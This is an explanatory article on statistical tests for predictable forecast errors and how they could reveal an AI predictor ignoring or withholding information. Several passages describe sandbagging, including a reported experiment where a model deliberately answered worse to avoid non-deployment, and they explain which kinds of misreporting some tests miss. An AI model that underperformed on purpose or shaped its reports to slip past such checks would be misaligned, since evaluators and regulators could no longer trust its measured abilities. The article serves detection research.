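# Predictable errors as evidence that an AI predictor is withholding or ignoring information

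## What does a predictable error say about a predictor?

Most forecast evaluation measures accuracy, meaning how close predictions come to what later happens. Since the 1960s, economists have also studied whether forecasters waste information. If a forecaster uses everything it knows and reports its view honestly, nothing it knew at the time should help anyone predict whether its forecasts will turn out too high or too low. If something it knew does predict this, the forecaster could have made better forecasts with the information it had.

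Economists developed the idea to study people and firms. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) proposed that firms' expectations tend to match the predictions of the relevant economic theory, because information is scarce and the economy generally does not waste it. *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) examined records of business forecasts. One set of forecasts of US gross national product for 1953 to 1963 averaged $447.3 billion, while the true figure averaged $458.1 billion. A forecaster who noticed this pattern could add the average shortfall to each forecast.

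The same reasoning applies to AI systems that make predictions. An AI system might give a poor prediction because it handled the evidence badly, but an additional worry is that it might work out a good prediction and report a different one. A tester may find a pattern in the errors in either case, and it is difficult to infer the cause from the pattern.

### Forecasts, outcomes and information

A forecaster is any person or system that states a value for a quantity before learning its true value, called the outcome. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. This sign convention is usual in econometrics, though some papers, including Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, reverse it.

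AI forecasters mostly answer yes-or-no questions. The forecast is a probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked language models 287 such questions as of a past date, 1 July 2026, and scored the answers against the known results. One question asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics settled it on 13 August. A model that answered 0.7 would have an error of +0.3 if growth exceeded 0.6% and −0.7 if it did not.

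The information set is everything the forecaster had when it made the forecast. Wang and colleagues allow their models to use whatever was public before the forecast date. In the growth example, the quarter had ended by 1 July, but its growth figure was not yet public, so the figure is outside the set. A model may have less information than the rules allow. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight models that could search for evidence, read less than one page per question on average, so it never saw most of the published evidence. A model may also have more information than the rules allow, because it may have learned later facts in training, which no search filter can remove. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a forecast date later than the models' training cutoffs.

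A signal is a piece of the information set that bears on the outcome. A forecast is efficient if nobody could predict its errors from the information set. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, describes an efficient forecast as one that contains all the information available at the time. Mincer and Zarnowitz used "efficient" more narrowly, for forecasts whose errors do not correlate with the forecasts themselves. A forecaster always knows its own forecast, so the broader condition includes theirs.

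### Why efficient forecasts have unpredictable errors

The result rests on an assumption about what the forecaster is trying to do. Suppose it faces squared-error loss, a penalty equal to the square of the forecast error. Write y for the outcome, f for the forecast, I for the information set and m for the conditional mean E[y | I], the average outcome over all cases in which the forecaster would have had exactly this information. The expected penalty splits into three terms:

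E[(y − f)² | I] = E[(y − m)² | I] + 2(m − f) · E[y − m | I] + (m − f)²

The middle term is zero, because y differs from its own conditional mean by zero on average. The first term does not depend on the forecast at all. Only the last is under the forecaster's control, and it vanishes when f = m. So the best report is the conditional mean, and the error of that report, e = y − m, satisfies

E[e | I] = 0.

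For any signal x in the information set, averaging over cases gives E[x · e] = E[x · E[e | I]] = 0, so the signal is uncorrelated with the error. The same holds for any function of the signal and any combination of signals. Statisticians call this property orthogonality. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, describe it as the key property of optimal forecast errors, the one from which all the others follow.

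If the average error given x is a nonzero b(x), then adding b(x) to the forecast lowers the expected penalty by the average of b(x)². So someone who knows x could always improve a forecast whose error is predictable from x.

An efficient forecast can still have large errors. Diebold and Lopez give the extreme case of a series that is pure noise around zero, where the best forecast is zero every time and looks nothing like the outcomes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster that always answers 0.5. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the remaining error came from evidence the model misused and how much came from events nobody could have foreseen. The size of the errors can also be predictable. An efficient forecast of 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.09 and an efficient forecast of 0.5 has one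 of 0.25, so anyone can foresee that the second will miss by more on average. But nobody with the same information can foresee that an efficient forecast will be too high or too low on average.

For yes-or-no events, the conditional mean is the probability of the event, so a forecaster under squared-error loss does best by stating the probability it believes. Forecasting researchers call the average squared error on such questions the Brier score, and developers now train models on it directly. This rewards accurate probabilities but doesn't guarantee them. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 7,000 resolved news questions with the Brier score as its reward. On 965 new questions, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 11 percentage points to about 6. Chance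 produces some gap in any sample, but any gap beyond that is a predictable error, because someone who knows the model's stated probability can predict it.

### The late projects

In an invented example, an AI system forecasts whether projects will finish late. Half of the projects have a warning from a supplier. The chance of lateness is 0.6 with a warning and 0.4 without one. The system gives a 0.5 chance of lateness for every project.

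Suppose 60% of projects with a warning finish late, compared with 40% of the rest. A forecaster that gives every project a 0.5 chance of being late has an error of +0.5 when a project is late and −0.5 when it is on time. Its average error is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1 for projects with a warning and −0.1 for the rest, so the warning predicts the errors. A forecaster that answered 0.6 for projects with a warning and 0.4 for the rest would still be wrong about single projects, by +0.4 or −0.6 where there is a warning, but those errors would average 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

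The usual measures of forecasting skill would hardly show the difference. The forecaster that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the frequencies, since half of all the projects finish late. Its Brier score is 0.25, which, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, is what a constant answer of 50% earns on any set of questions. Using the warning would lower the score to 0.24, an improvement of 0.01, which is the square of the average error of 0.1, consistent with the derivation. To find the unused information, a tester has to sort the errors by the warning or use a regression, which statistically fits the errors to information available at the time.

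### Lacking, ignoring and withholding

The forecaster may have answered 0.5 because the warnings were in a purchasing system it could not read. In that case, nothing in its information set distinguished one project from another, so 0.5 was an efficient forecast. The tester can predict the forecaster's errors only because the tester has the warnings.

Another possibility is that the warning was in the project file and the forecaster ignored it without any purpose in doing so. Wang and colleagues logged the research their models did before answering and found lapses of roughly this kind. Some models trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, and some applied correct evidence to the wrong case. A third failure, following a public consensus that proved wrong, is weaker evidence of wasted information, because a consensus can be the best guide available even when it is mistaken.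 Showing that forecasts are inefficient takes a pattern of errors across many of them, not one bad outcome.

The last possibility is withholding, in which the forecaster read the warning, worked out 0.6, and reported 0.5. Unlike lacking a signal, ignoring or withholding one is an omission, because the forecaster knows the signal but the forecast doesn't fully reflect it.

The forecasts and outcomes are the same in all three cases, so the errors are too, averaging +0.1 with a warning and −0.1 without. No analysis of those errors alone can separate the three cases, however large the sample. Muth encountered part of this problem in 1961. To model firms that give the latest news too little weight when they forecast a price, he multiplied the proper weight by a factor below one. He then modelled a market in which every firm weighs the news properly but some receive it a period late. The formula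 for the average expectation was identical, but the factor now represented the share of firms that had the news on time.

Withholding is the case that worries AI safety researchers, who study it as a form of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by an AI system on a task or evaluation. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that if models can strategically underperform when developers or regulators measure their capabilities, rules that rely on those measurements will systematically underestimate what the models can do. On a forecasting task, the plainest form of sandbagging is to withhold a better forecast. A model could also sandbag by deliberately not opening the project file, in which case it would have no better forecast to withhold.

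### What a reward model predicts

Forecasters of news events are not the only AI predictors whose errors a tester can examine. A reward model is a model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer; its scores then serve to train another model, such as a chatbot. In the standard design, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the reward model gives each of two answers a score, r₁ and r₂, and the difference between the scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

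P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of about 0.4 for the first answer gives 0.6. This prediction has all the parts of a forecast, even if the judge has already chosen. The information set includes the question, the two answers, and whatever the model learned in training. The outcome is the judge's choice, 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Training uses a logarithmic penalty instead of squared error, but reporting the true probability of the choice still minimizes the expected penalty.

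The outcome being predicted is the judge's choice, not the quality of the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the model learns to approximate human preferences, while the true reward is unobserved.

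A predictor's measured error depends on what its predictions are compared with. Suppose judges choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, experts find the longer one better in exactly half of the pairs, and length is the only useful signal. An efficient reward model learns the judges' habit and gives the longer answer a 0.6 probability of being chosen. Its average error on the longer answer is zero against the judges' choices but −0.1 against the experts' verdicts, so a tester who used the verdicts could wrongly conclude that the model mishandles length. A reward model that gave 0.5 would agree with the experts but have predictable errors against the choices it was supposed to predict.

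### From error to omission, and from omission to intent

Two separate inferences lie between a predictable error and the conclusion that an AI system underperformed on purpose.

The first step is to infer an omission from the predictable error. This requires that the pattern be real and not an accident of the sample, that the outcome match what the predictor was trying to predict, and that the predictor was aiming for the conditional mean, since other objectives can make a biased forecast the best one. Above all, the signal must have been in the predictor's information set. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, thought this last condition was nearly impossible to establish for human forecasters, because outsiders cannot know what a forecaster's information set contains and the forecaster would often struggle to list it. With an AI system, the tester can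 at least put the signal in the prompt.

Finding no predictable errors shows less than it may seem to. Diebold and Lopez distinguish partial optimality, where a chosen part of the available information doesn't predict the errors, from full optimality, where none of it does. Only partial optimality can be tested. If a tester finds that supplier warnings don't predict the errors, the forecaster may still have left out the weather.

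The second inference, from omission to intent, requires evidence beyond the errors themselves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments that provided such evidence. In one, researchers told a model to give a wrong answer wherever the right one might provide dangerous information. It answered wrongly, but it readily gave the correct answers under control instructions, which shows that it knew them. In the other, the model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and was warned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse with the warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. For the late projects, evidence like that from the first experiment would be the same model forecasting 0.6 from the same file under a different instruction.

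## How are forecasts tested for unused information?

The main tests differ in the information they compare with the forecast errors. The simplest uses nothing but the forecast.

### Outcomes and forecasts

Mincer and Zarnowitz tested whether errors depend on the forecast itself by fitting a straight line to pairs of outcomes y and forecasts f:

y = α + βf + v

Here v is the part of the outcome that the line leaves unexplained. The null hypothesis, the claim the test can reject, is that both α = 0 and β = 1. In that case the outcome equals the forecast on average, whatever the forecast was. Subtracting f from both sides gives e = α + (β − 1)f + v, which is an efficiency regression with the forecast as its explanatory variable.

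If forecasts are right on average but β is below one, they are too spread out, so the high ones tend to be too high and the low ones too low. For probabilities, this is called overconfidence. If events forecast at 90% happen 80% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen 20% of the time, the fitted line has β = 0.75 and α = 0.125. If β is above one, the forecasts are not spread out enough.

All nine sets of business forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz tested had slopes below one. Eight of the slopes were between 0.91 and 0.97, but the slope for forecasts of business spending on plant and equipment was 0.605. Those forecasts varied more from year to year than the spending did, with a standard deviation of $5.2 billion compared with $3.8 billion. The fitted line would have corrected a forecast of $40 billion to about $37.5 billion, and one of $25 billion to about $28.4 billion.

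The regression also divides the average squared error into three parts:

E[e²] = (E[e])² + (1 − β)² · Var(f) + Var(v)

The squared average error measures bias, the term with β measures the error from forecasts that vary too much or too little, and Var(v) is the error that no straight-line correction can remove. For plant and equipment the shares were 4%, 44% and 52%, so the best straight-line correction would have removed nearly half of the average squared error. That correction was calculated in hindsight from only ten years of forecasts, so a forecaster in 1953 could not have known it.

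This regression doesn't work for the late projects. If a forecaster gives every project a 0.5 chance of being late, its forecasts don't vary, so there is no slope to estimate. Its average error is also zero, so the tester has to check whether the supplier's warning predicts the errors.

### Errors and known signals

The general efficiency regression puts any known signal z on the right-hand side:

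e = c + δz + ε

The null hypothesis is that c and δ are both zero. The coefficient δ is the change in the average error when z rises by one unit. For the late projects, z is 1 if there is a warning and 0 if not. The regression gives c = −0.1 and δ = +0.2, which matches the average errors of −0.1 without a warning and +0.1 with one. A tester with several signals adds a term for each.

Forecasts can pass the Mincer-Zarnowitz test even when other available information predicts their errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, showed this with US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. They averaged the answers in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists at banks, firms and universities. The average forecast alone did not predict the errors, but four other variables did: past inflation, the three-month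 Treasury bill rate, the change in oil prices, and unemployment. Coibion and Gorodnichenko lagged each variable by a quarter to make sure the forecasters could have known it.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko did not put much weight on this result. They had picked the four variables because earlier studies found that they predicted forecast errors, and a researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find one that seems to. With 20 unrelated and useless signals, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to predict the errors is 64%. Even when a variable really does predict the errors, the test doesn't reveal much about why. A nonzero coefficient on last quarter's unemployment could arise because forecasters reasoned badly or because they received the news late.

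### Revisions and earlier revisions

One way to avoid shopping for signals is to use only the forecaster's own record. Nordhaus tested what he called weak efficiency, for which the information set consists of all past forecasts. Many forecasters predict the same event repeatedly as it approaches. Write f_t for the forecast at date t and r_t = f_t − f_{t−1} for the revision. If forecasts are efficient, past revisions should predict neither the later revisions nor the errors. A regression for the revisions is

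r_t = a + b · r_{t−1} + ε

with the null hypothesis that a and b are zero. A positive b means that one upward revision tends to follow another, as if the forecaster let the news into the forecast in instalments. Anyone watching could then predict the next revision from the last one, and the forecaster could have made the whole change at once.

Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation between successive revisions was positive in 50 of his 51 tests. If the forecasts were efficient, roughly half of the correlations should have been negative by chance. It is also hard to argue that the forecasters lacked the information, since they had made the earlier forecasts themselves.

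### Errors and the latest revision

Coibion and Gorodnichenko combined the two approaches. Their error-revision regression has the forecast error on the left and the latest revision on the right:

y − F_t = c + β(F_t − F_{t−1}) + ε

F is the average forecast across the survey. The null hypothesis is again that both coefficients are zero. If β is positive, outcomes tend to land beyond the new forecast in the direction of the revision, so the forecast moved too little (underreaction). If β is negative, the forecast moved too far (overreaction).

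For the US inflation forecasts, they estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation later exceeded the new forecast by 1.23 points on average. The paper's final 2015 version has a similar estimate, which *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) gives as 1.2.

Unlike a coefficient on unemployment, this one has a direct interpretation. Suppose that each quarter a share λ of forecasters receives no new information and repeats its old view, while the rest move to the best available forecast, m. The average is then

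F_t = (1 − λ)m + λF_{t−1}

and rearranging gives

m − F_t = [λ / (1 − λ)] · (F_t − F_{t−1})

The outcome differs from m only by an unpredictable error, so β = λ/(1 − λ), and an estimated β of 1.23 implies that λ is about 0.55. In this model, the average forecaster updates every six to seven months. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also showed that the same regression follows from a second model, in which everyone updates all the time but sees only a noisy version of the truth. In that model, the estimate implies that forecasters give new information a weight of less than one half.

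Both models also imply that nothing else predicts the errors once the regression includes the revision. Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices did lose their statistical significance, but unemployment did not.

A third model fits the same equation, and in this one the forecaster is not reporting honestly. Suppose a forecaster knows m but dislikes changing its published view, perhaps because clients want a consistent story. It minimizes its expected squared error plus a penalty of α times the squared revision. The best report then satisfies

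m − F_t = α(F_t − F_{t−1})

With α = 1.23, a tester would see the same coefficient as before, even though this forecaster is withholding information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko thought concern for reputation was unlikely to explain their results, because they found similar patterns in consumers' expectations and in those implied by financial markets. The regression on the professional forecasts could not have shown whether concern for reputation was the explanation.

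### Why an average can fail when every forecaster passes

In the noisy-information model, each individual forecast is efficient, but the average forecast has predictable errors. For example, suppose an outcome y is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so everybody starts with a forecast of 0. Each forecaster then sees a private signal s, which is y plus noise that also has variance 1. Half of the variance in s comes from noise, so the best forecast is s/2.

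For one forecaster, the revision is s/2 and the error is y − s/2. Their covariance is Cov(y, s)/2 − Var(s)/4 = 1/2 − 2/4 = 0, so the revision does not predict the error. Averaging over a very large number of forecasters with independent noise cancels the noise. The average forecast, its revision and its error are then all y/2, which gives β = 1. Each forecaster was right to discount its own noisy signal, but the average forecast still includes that discount after the noise has canceled.

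Even a few forecasters produce the effect. With n forecasters, β in this example is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.33 for two, 0.67 for five and 0.82 for ten.

The average is still more accurate than its members. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.5 for a single forecaster and 0.25 for the average of a very large group. Someone who saw the average could reduce the error further by doubling it, but no individual forecaster could have done so without seeing the average. Coibion and Gorodnichenko make the same point about the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members do not see the average when they submit their own forecasts.

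This matters for AI systems because testers often ask the same question several times and average the answers. Suppose an event has a 50% chance beforehand, and two runs of the same system search the web separately. Each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 0.7, and the two pieces are independent once the outcome is fixed. Someone with both pieces should answer 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The average of the two runs is only 0.7, so over many such cases it will be too low by about 0.14, even though each run used everything it found. To find out whether the system wastes information, a tester should compare each run's errors with what that run had read.

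Averaging across runs helps when every run reads the same file and the answers vary only because the system generates text partly at random. A random increase in one answer makes the latest revision larger and the error smaller by the same amount. This pushes β below zero, so a single run can look like overreaction even when the system weighs the evidence correctly on average. Averaging cancels the random part, and it loses no private evidence because no run has any.

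### What individual forecasters do

Bordalo and colleagues ran the error-revision regression on both average and individual forecasts. They used 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and from Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 large financial institutions. The individual version regresses each forecaster's error on that forecaster's own revision. If individual forecasters are rational, the slope should be zero even when they have different information.

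The average forecasts mostly underreacted. Their slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so in nine at the 5% level. The individual forecasts mostly overreacted, with a negative slope in 14 series, eight of them significant at the same level. Five series show the range:

| Forecast | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GDP price inflation | 1.41 | 0.18 |
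| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

For GDP price inflation, the individual slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as expected if forecasters are rational but have different information. That explanation fails for most of the other series. Individual forecasters revised their unemployment and short-term interest rate forecasts too little in response to their own news, and revised their forecasts of most other series too much.

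Bordalo and colleagues explain the combination by supposing that each forecaster overreacts to its own news, which makes individual slopes negative, and doesn't see anyone else's, which can still leave the average forecast moving too little. They estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more strongly than they should. Random noise in the recorded forecasts could also have produced the negative slopes, so they used the revision of a forecast for one quarter to predict the error of a forecast for another. The slopes stayed negative even though the same noise would no longer appear on both sides.

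Forecasters who reason correctly can also produce a negative slope. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, studied inflation forecasts that professionals post on Bloomberg terminals. The forecasters changed their numbers in only about 43% of months, although a new inflation figure came out every month. In Baley and Turén's model, forecasters process all their information correctly but, when they publish, balance accuracy against staying close to the consensus and avoiding revisions. Simulated forecasts from this model also had a significantly negative slope. So a failed test at the individual level shows that the published number was not the conditional mean, but the forecaster may privately have had the right one.

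### Tests that need no outcome

Outcomes can take years to arrive, and a tester may want to check an AI system's forecasts before then. Revisions make this possible. If π_t is an efficient probability forecast at date t, then

E[π_{t+1} | I_t] = E[ E[y | I_{t+1}] | I_t ] = E[y | I_t] = π_t

The best prediction of the next forecast is the current forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A forecaster that expects to answer 0.7 tomorrow should answer 0.7 today. More generally, no function of the information the forecaster had at date t should predict the next change. Nordhaus's condition on revisions and many other tests follow from this property.

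The derivation assumes that a forecaster still has all its earlier information when it makes a later forecast. A language model that starts each session afresh may lose everything it read in previous sessions. Its forecasts can then drift predictably back toward its starting view, even if each one is efficient given the evidence the model has at the time. A tester can prevent this by including all the earlier evidence in each new prompt.

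Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test of whether someone changes their mind too much. They define two quantities for a series of probabilities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes, Σ(π_{t+1} − π_t)².
- Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Uncertainty reduction is its value at the start minus its value at the end.

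For a rational forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. Over a single step, movement minus uncertainty reduction is (2π_t − 1)(π_t − π_{t+1}). The factor 2π_t − 1 is known at date t, and the expected change in the forecast is zero, so the product averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 0.25. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 0.5 and then goes to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast falls to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

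Forecasts move too much when the forecaster overreacts to news or gives too little weight to its earlier beliefs. They swing back and forth without the forecaster becoming any surer. Underreaction causes too little movement, so the forecaster becomes sure without having revised its forecasts enough. In simulations with 100 series of forecasts, the movement test detected a mild underreaction 63% of the time, compared with 14% for a regression of each forecast change on the previous one.

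Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts had 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. That figure includes a last step to the known outcome, which most volunteers had not entered. Without that step, the excess was 32%. Augenblick and Rabin also tested a computer program that estimates each team's chance of winning during a baseball game. Over 11,753 games, the program's movement was 7% too small, which was far too consistent to be chance. So the test can find a flaw in an algorithm without knowledge of how the algorithm works.

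Random variation in answers also counts as movement. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each forecast adds an average of 2σ² to the movement at every step. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that explaining the volunteers' excess movement would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13 for forecasts near 0.5, which they thought implausibly high. A tester can measure an AI system's noise by asking it the same question many times.

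The movement test misses some errors. The factor 2π_t − 1 is zero when the forecast is 0.5, so a forecaster that always drifted from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass on that step. More seriously for detecting unused information, a forecaster can pass while leaving out the same signal every time. If it handles everything else properly, its forecasts are efficient for the information it does use, and past forecasts don't predict how they will change.

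A tester who has the missing signal can sometimes detect the omission before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI system ignores supplier warnings but reacts to missed deadlines. Projects with a warning miss more deadlines, so the system's forecasts for them will rise on average as the deadlines pass, and the tester can use the warning to predict those revisions. If the system always forecasts 0.5, there are no revisions to predict, and the tester needs the outcomes to detect the omission.

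### Testing a whole class of functions

The regressions described so far use a few variables that a tester picked. Computer scientists have developed versions that cover a whole class of functions at once. They were mostly interested in fairness to groups of people, but their definitions also apply to predictable errors.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that predicts the same probability of loan repayment for every member of a community, equal to the community's average. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the community, but too low for its well-qualified members. Giving every project a 0.5 chance of being late fails in the same way.

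When an auditor finds a group that did better than predicted, the algorithm may have neglected evidence, or the group may have been lucky. Perfect forecasts for every possible group are unattainable, because somebody can always pick out the lucky people afterwards. "Multicalibration: Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" proposes fixing in advance a class of groups that a limited computation, such as a small decision tree, could identify from the data, and requiring good forecasts for every group in it. An efficiency test built this way checks forecasts against everything that a stated class of functions can extract from the data, instead of everything the forecaster knew.

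The weaker of the two requirements is multiaccuracy. Let x be the data about a case, p(x) the forecast, and C a class of functions c(x) with values between −1 and 1. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, define a predictor as multiaccurate, up to a tolerance τ, if

|E[c(x) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ τ for every c in C.

If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the expression equals the group's average error multiplied by its share of all cases. In the late-projects example, the average error is 0.1 for projects with a warning, and half of all projects have one, so the expression equals 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Because the error is multiplied by the group's share, a test that tolerates small values can miss large errors in small groups. If only 1% of projects had a warning, the same average error would give a value of 0.001.

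A linear efficiency regression is a special case. Take a regression of the error e on a constant and signals z₁ to z_k, where no signal is a linear combination of the others and the constant. Write z for the list of all these variables, including the constant. With unlimited data, the least-squares coefficients are

δ = (E[zz′])⁻¹ E[ze]

Because the matrix E[zz′] is invertible, the coefficients are all zero exactly when E[ze] = 0, that is, when E[e] = 0 and E[z_j · e] = 0 for every signal z_j. After rescaling the signals to lie between −1 and 1, this condition is multiaccuracy with zero tolerance for the class {1, z₁, …, z_k}. A richer class might also contain products of signals, thresholds or the outputs of a neural network.

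Multicalibration is stricter, because it applies the condition separately at each value of the forecast:

E[ |E[c(x) · (y − p(x)) | p(x)]| ] ≤ τ for every c in C.

When c = 1, this condition is ordinary calibration. When c indicates membership in a group, the condition requires calibration within that group, so the event should occur for about 70% of the group's members who receive a forecast of 0.7.

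The difference matters when errors cancel. Suppose a system gives half of a new set of projects a 0.8 chance of lateness and the other half 0.4, and that half of the projects at each forecast have a warning. The actual rates of lateness are:

| Forecast | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The system is calibrated overall, since 80% of the projects given 0.8 are late, as are 40% of those given 0.4. Its average error is zero both for projects with a warning and for those without, so it is multiaccurate for the warning. A regression of errors on the forecast and the warning would show no pattern. But among projects with a warning, forecasts of 0.8 are too high by 0.2 on average, and forecasts of 0.4 are too low by 0.2. The system is therefore not multicalibrated, and a tester could detect this by adding the product of the warning and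 the forecast to the regression.

Multicalibration, the stricter condition, takes more data to satisfy. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, worked out how many examples an algorithm needs to learn a predictor with a given tolerance ε. For a class of moderate size, the number grows roughly as 1/ε³ for multicalibration. For multiaccuracy combined with overall calibration, it grows roughly as 1/ε^2.5 if the predictor may randomize its forecasts. For these randomized predictors, the number grows only with the logarithm of the class's size.

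Some predictors satisfy the weaker condition automatically. Casacuberta and colleagues note that minimizing squared error over a class of functions produces a multiaccurate predictor for that class. This happens for the same reason that least squares in ordinary regression leaves residuals uncorrelated with the explanatory variables. When a developer fits a model this way, a linear efficiency regression on the training data will show no predictable error if it uses only signals from that class. To find unused information, the tester needs new cases or functions that the model could not fit.

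## What traces do different kinds of omission leave in the errors?

Suppose the AI system in the late-projects example reads every supplier warning and works out the correct chance of lateness, m, which is 0.6 with a warning and 0.4 without. It then reports a different number, f. The outcome differs from m only by chance, so the predictable part of the error is m − f. The traces a tester can find depend on how m − f varies from project to project.

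This section relies mainly on two regressions from the previous one. The first is e = c + δz, where z marks a warning. The second is the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression y = α + βf, whose slope is β = Cov(m, f)/Var(f). The calculations assume unlimited cases, so the coefficients contain no sampling error.

### Shifting, shrinking and adding noise

The simplest misreport lowers every forecast by 0.1, to 0.5 with a warning and 0.3 without. Then m − f is 0.1 for every project, so c = 0.1 and δ = 0. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 1, as it should be, but α is 0.1 instead of zero. These forecasts fully reflect the warning but not the base rate, since they average 0.4 while the overall share of projects that finish late is 0.5. A tester who looked only at the slope on the warning would find nothing wrong.

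A misreport that looks more cautious moves each forecast halfway to the base rate, to 0.55 and 0.45. The average error is now zero, but m − f is +0.05 with a warning and −0.05 without, so δ = 0.1. For the other regression, Cov(m, f) is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and Var(f) is 0.05² = 0.0025, so β = 2. To correct the forecasts, a tester would double their distance from 0.5. In general, if a forecaster reports a share k of the proper distance from the base rate, the slope is 1/k.

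If the system had forecast 0.5 before it opened the file, its revisions and average errors would both be ±0.05, so the error-revision slope would be 1. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's model, a forecaster that dislikes changing its published view would behave the same way if it cared equally about accuracy and consistency.

Noise has a different effect. Suppose the system randomly adds or subtracts 0.1, so it reports 0.7 or 0.5 for projects with a warning and 0.5 or 0.3 for the rest. The additions and subtractions cancel within each group, so the warning doesn't predict the errors, and both c and δ are zero. But the noise doubles the variance of the forecasts from 0.01 to 0.02 while their covariance with m stays at 0.01, so the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 0.5. Projects given a 0.7 chance of lateness are late only 60% of the time, and those given 0.3 are late 40%.

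A system that exaggerated the warning, by reporting 0.7 with one and 0.3 without, would have the same slope of 0.5, but the warning would predict its errors, with δ = −0.2. Repeated runs also distinguish noise from exaggeration. If a tester averages n answers whose noise is independent, the slope rises to n/(n + 1), or 0.8 for four answers, while the exaggerating system's slope stays at 0.5.

The tester should try the warning on its own before adding the forecast to the same regression. With both variables included, the noisy reports give

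e = 0.4 − f + 0.2z + ε

and the coefficient on the warning is 0.2, just as it is for a system that drops the warning altogether. The warning predicts the error here because it helps to identify the noise. If the system reports 0.5 for a project with a warning, it must have subtracted 0.1.

Noise is common in human forecasts. In *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) estimated the noise in inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They modelled how each forecaster responds to news that affects everyone and counted the remaining, unshared variation as noise. This let them measure noise without using outcomes. Noise made up 10% to 30% of the average squared error, about as much as bias did.

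Noise can push the error-revision slope down by a large amount. In *Noise in Expectations*, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) found that noise in financial analysts' forecasts grows with the forecast horizon, which reverses the sign of the slope at long horizons whether or not the analysts overreact. Juodis and Kučinskas were less inclined to attribute the negative slopes among professional macroeconomic forecasters to noise, because noise could explain them only if most of it were measurement error, such as a gap between what forecasters believed and what they wrote down.

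### Dropping the warning

If the system drops the warning and answers 0.5 every time, δ is still 0.2, even though the forecasts are calibrated. *Predictions as statements and decisions* calls this weakness a lack of resolution, meaning that the forecasts don't separate cases that the available data could distinguish.

Dropping a signal can also leave a trace on other signals. Suppose 80% of projects with a warning miss an early deadline, compared with 20% of the rest, and that a missed deadline says nothing about lateness beyond what the warning already says. A system that uses the warning is right to disregard the deadlines. Once it drops the warning, the deadlines become useful, because they partly reveal which projects had one. If it still answers 0.5 every time, its average error for projects that missed the deadline is

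0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = +0.06

and for the rest it is −0.06. A tester who has never seen a supplier warning could detect a problem from the deadlines alone.

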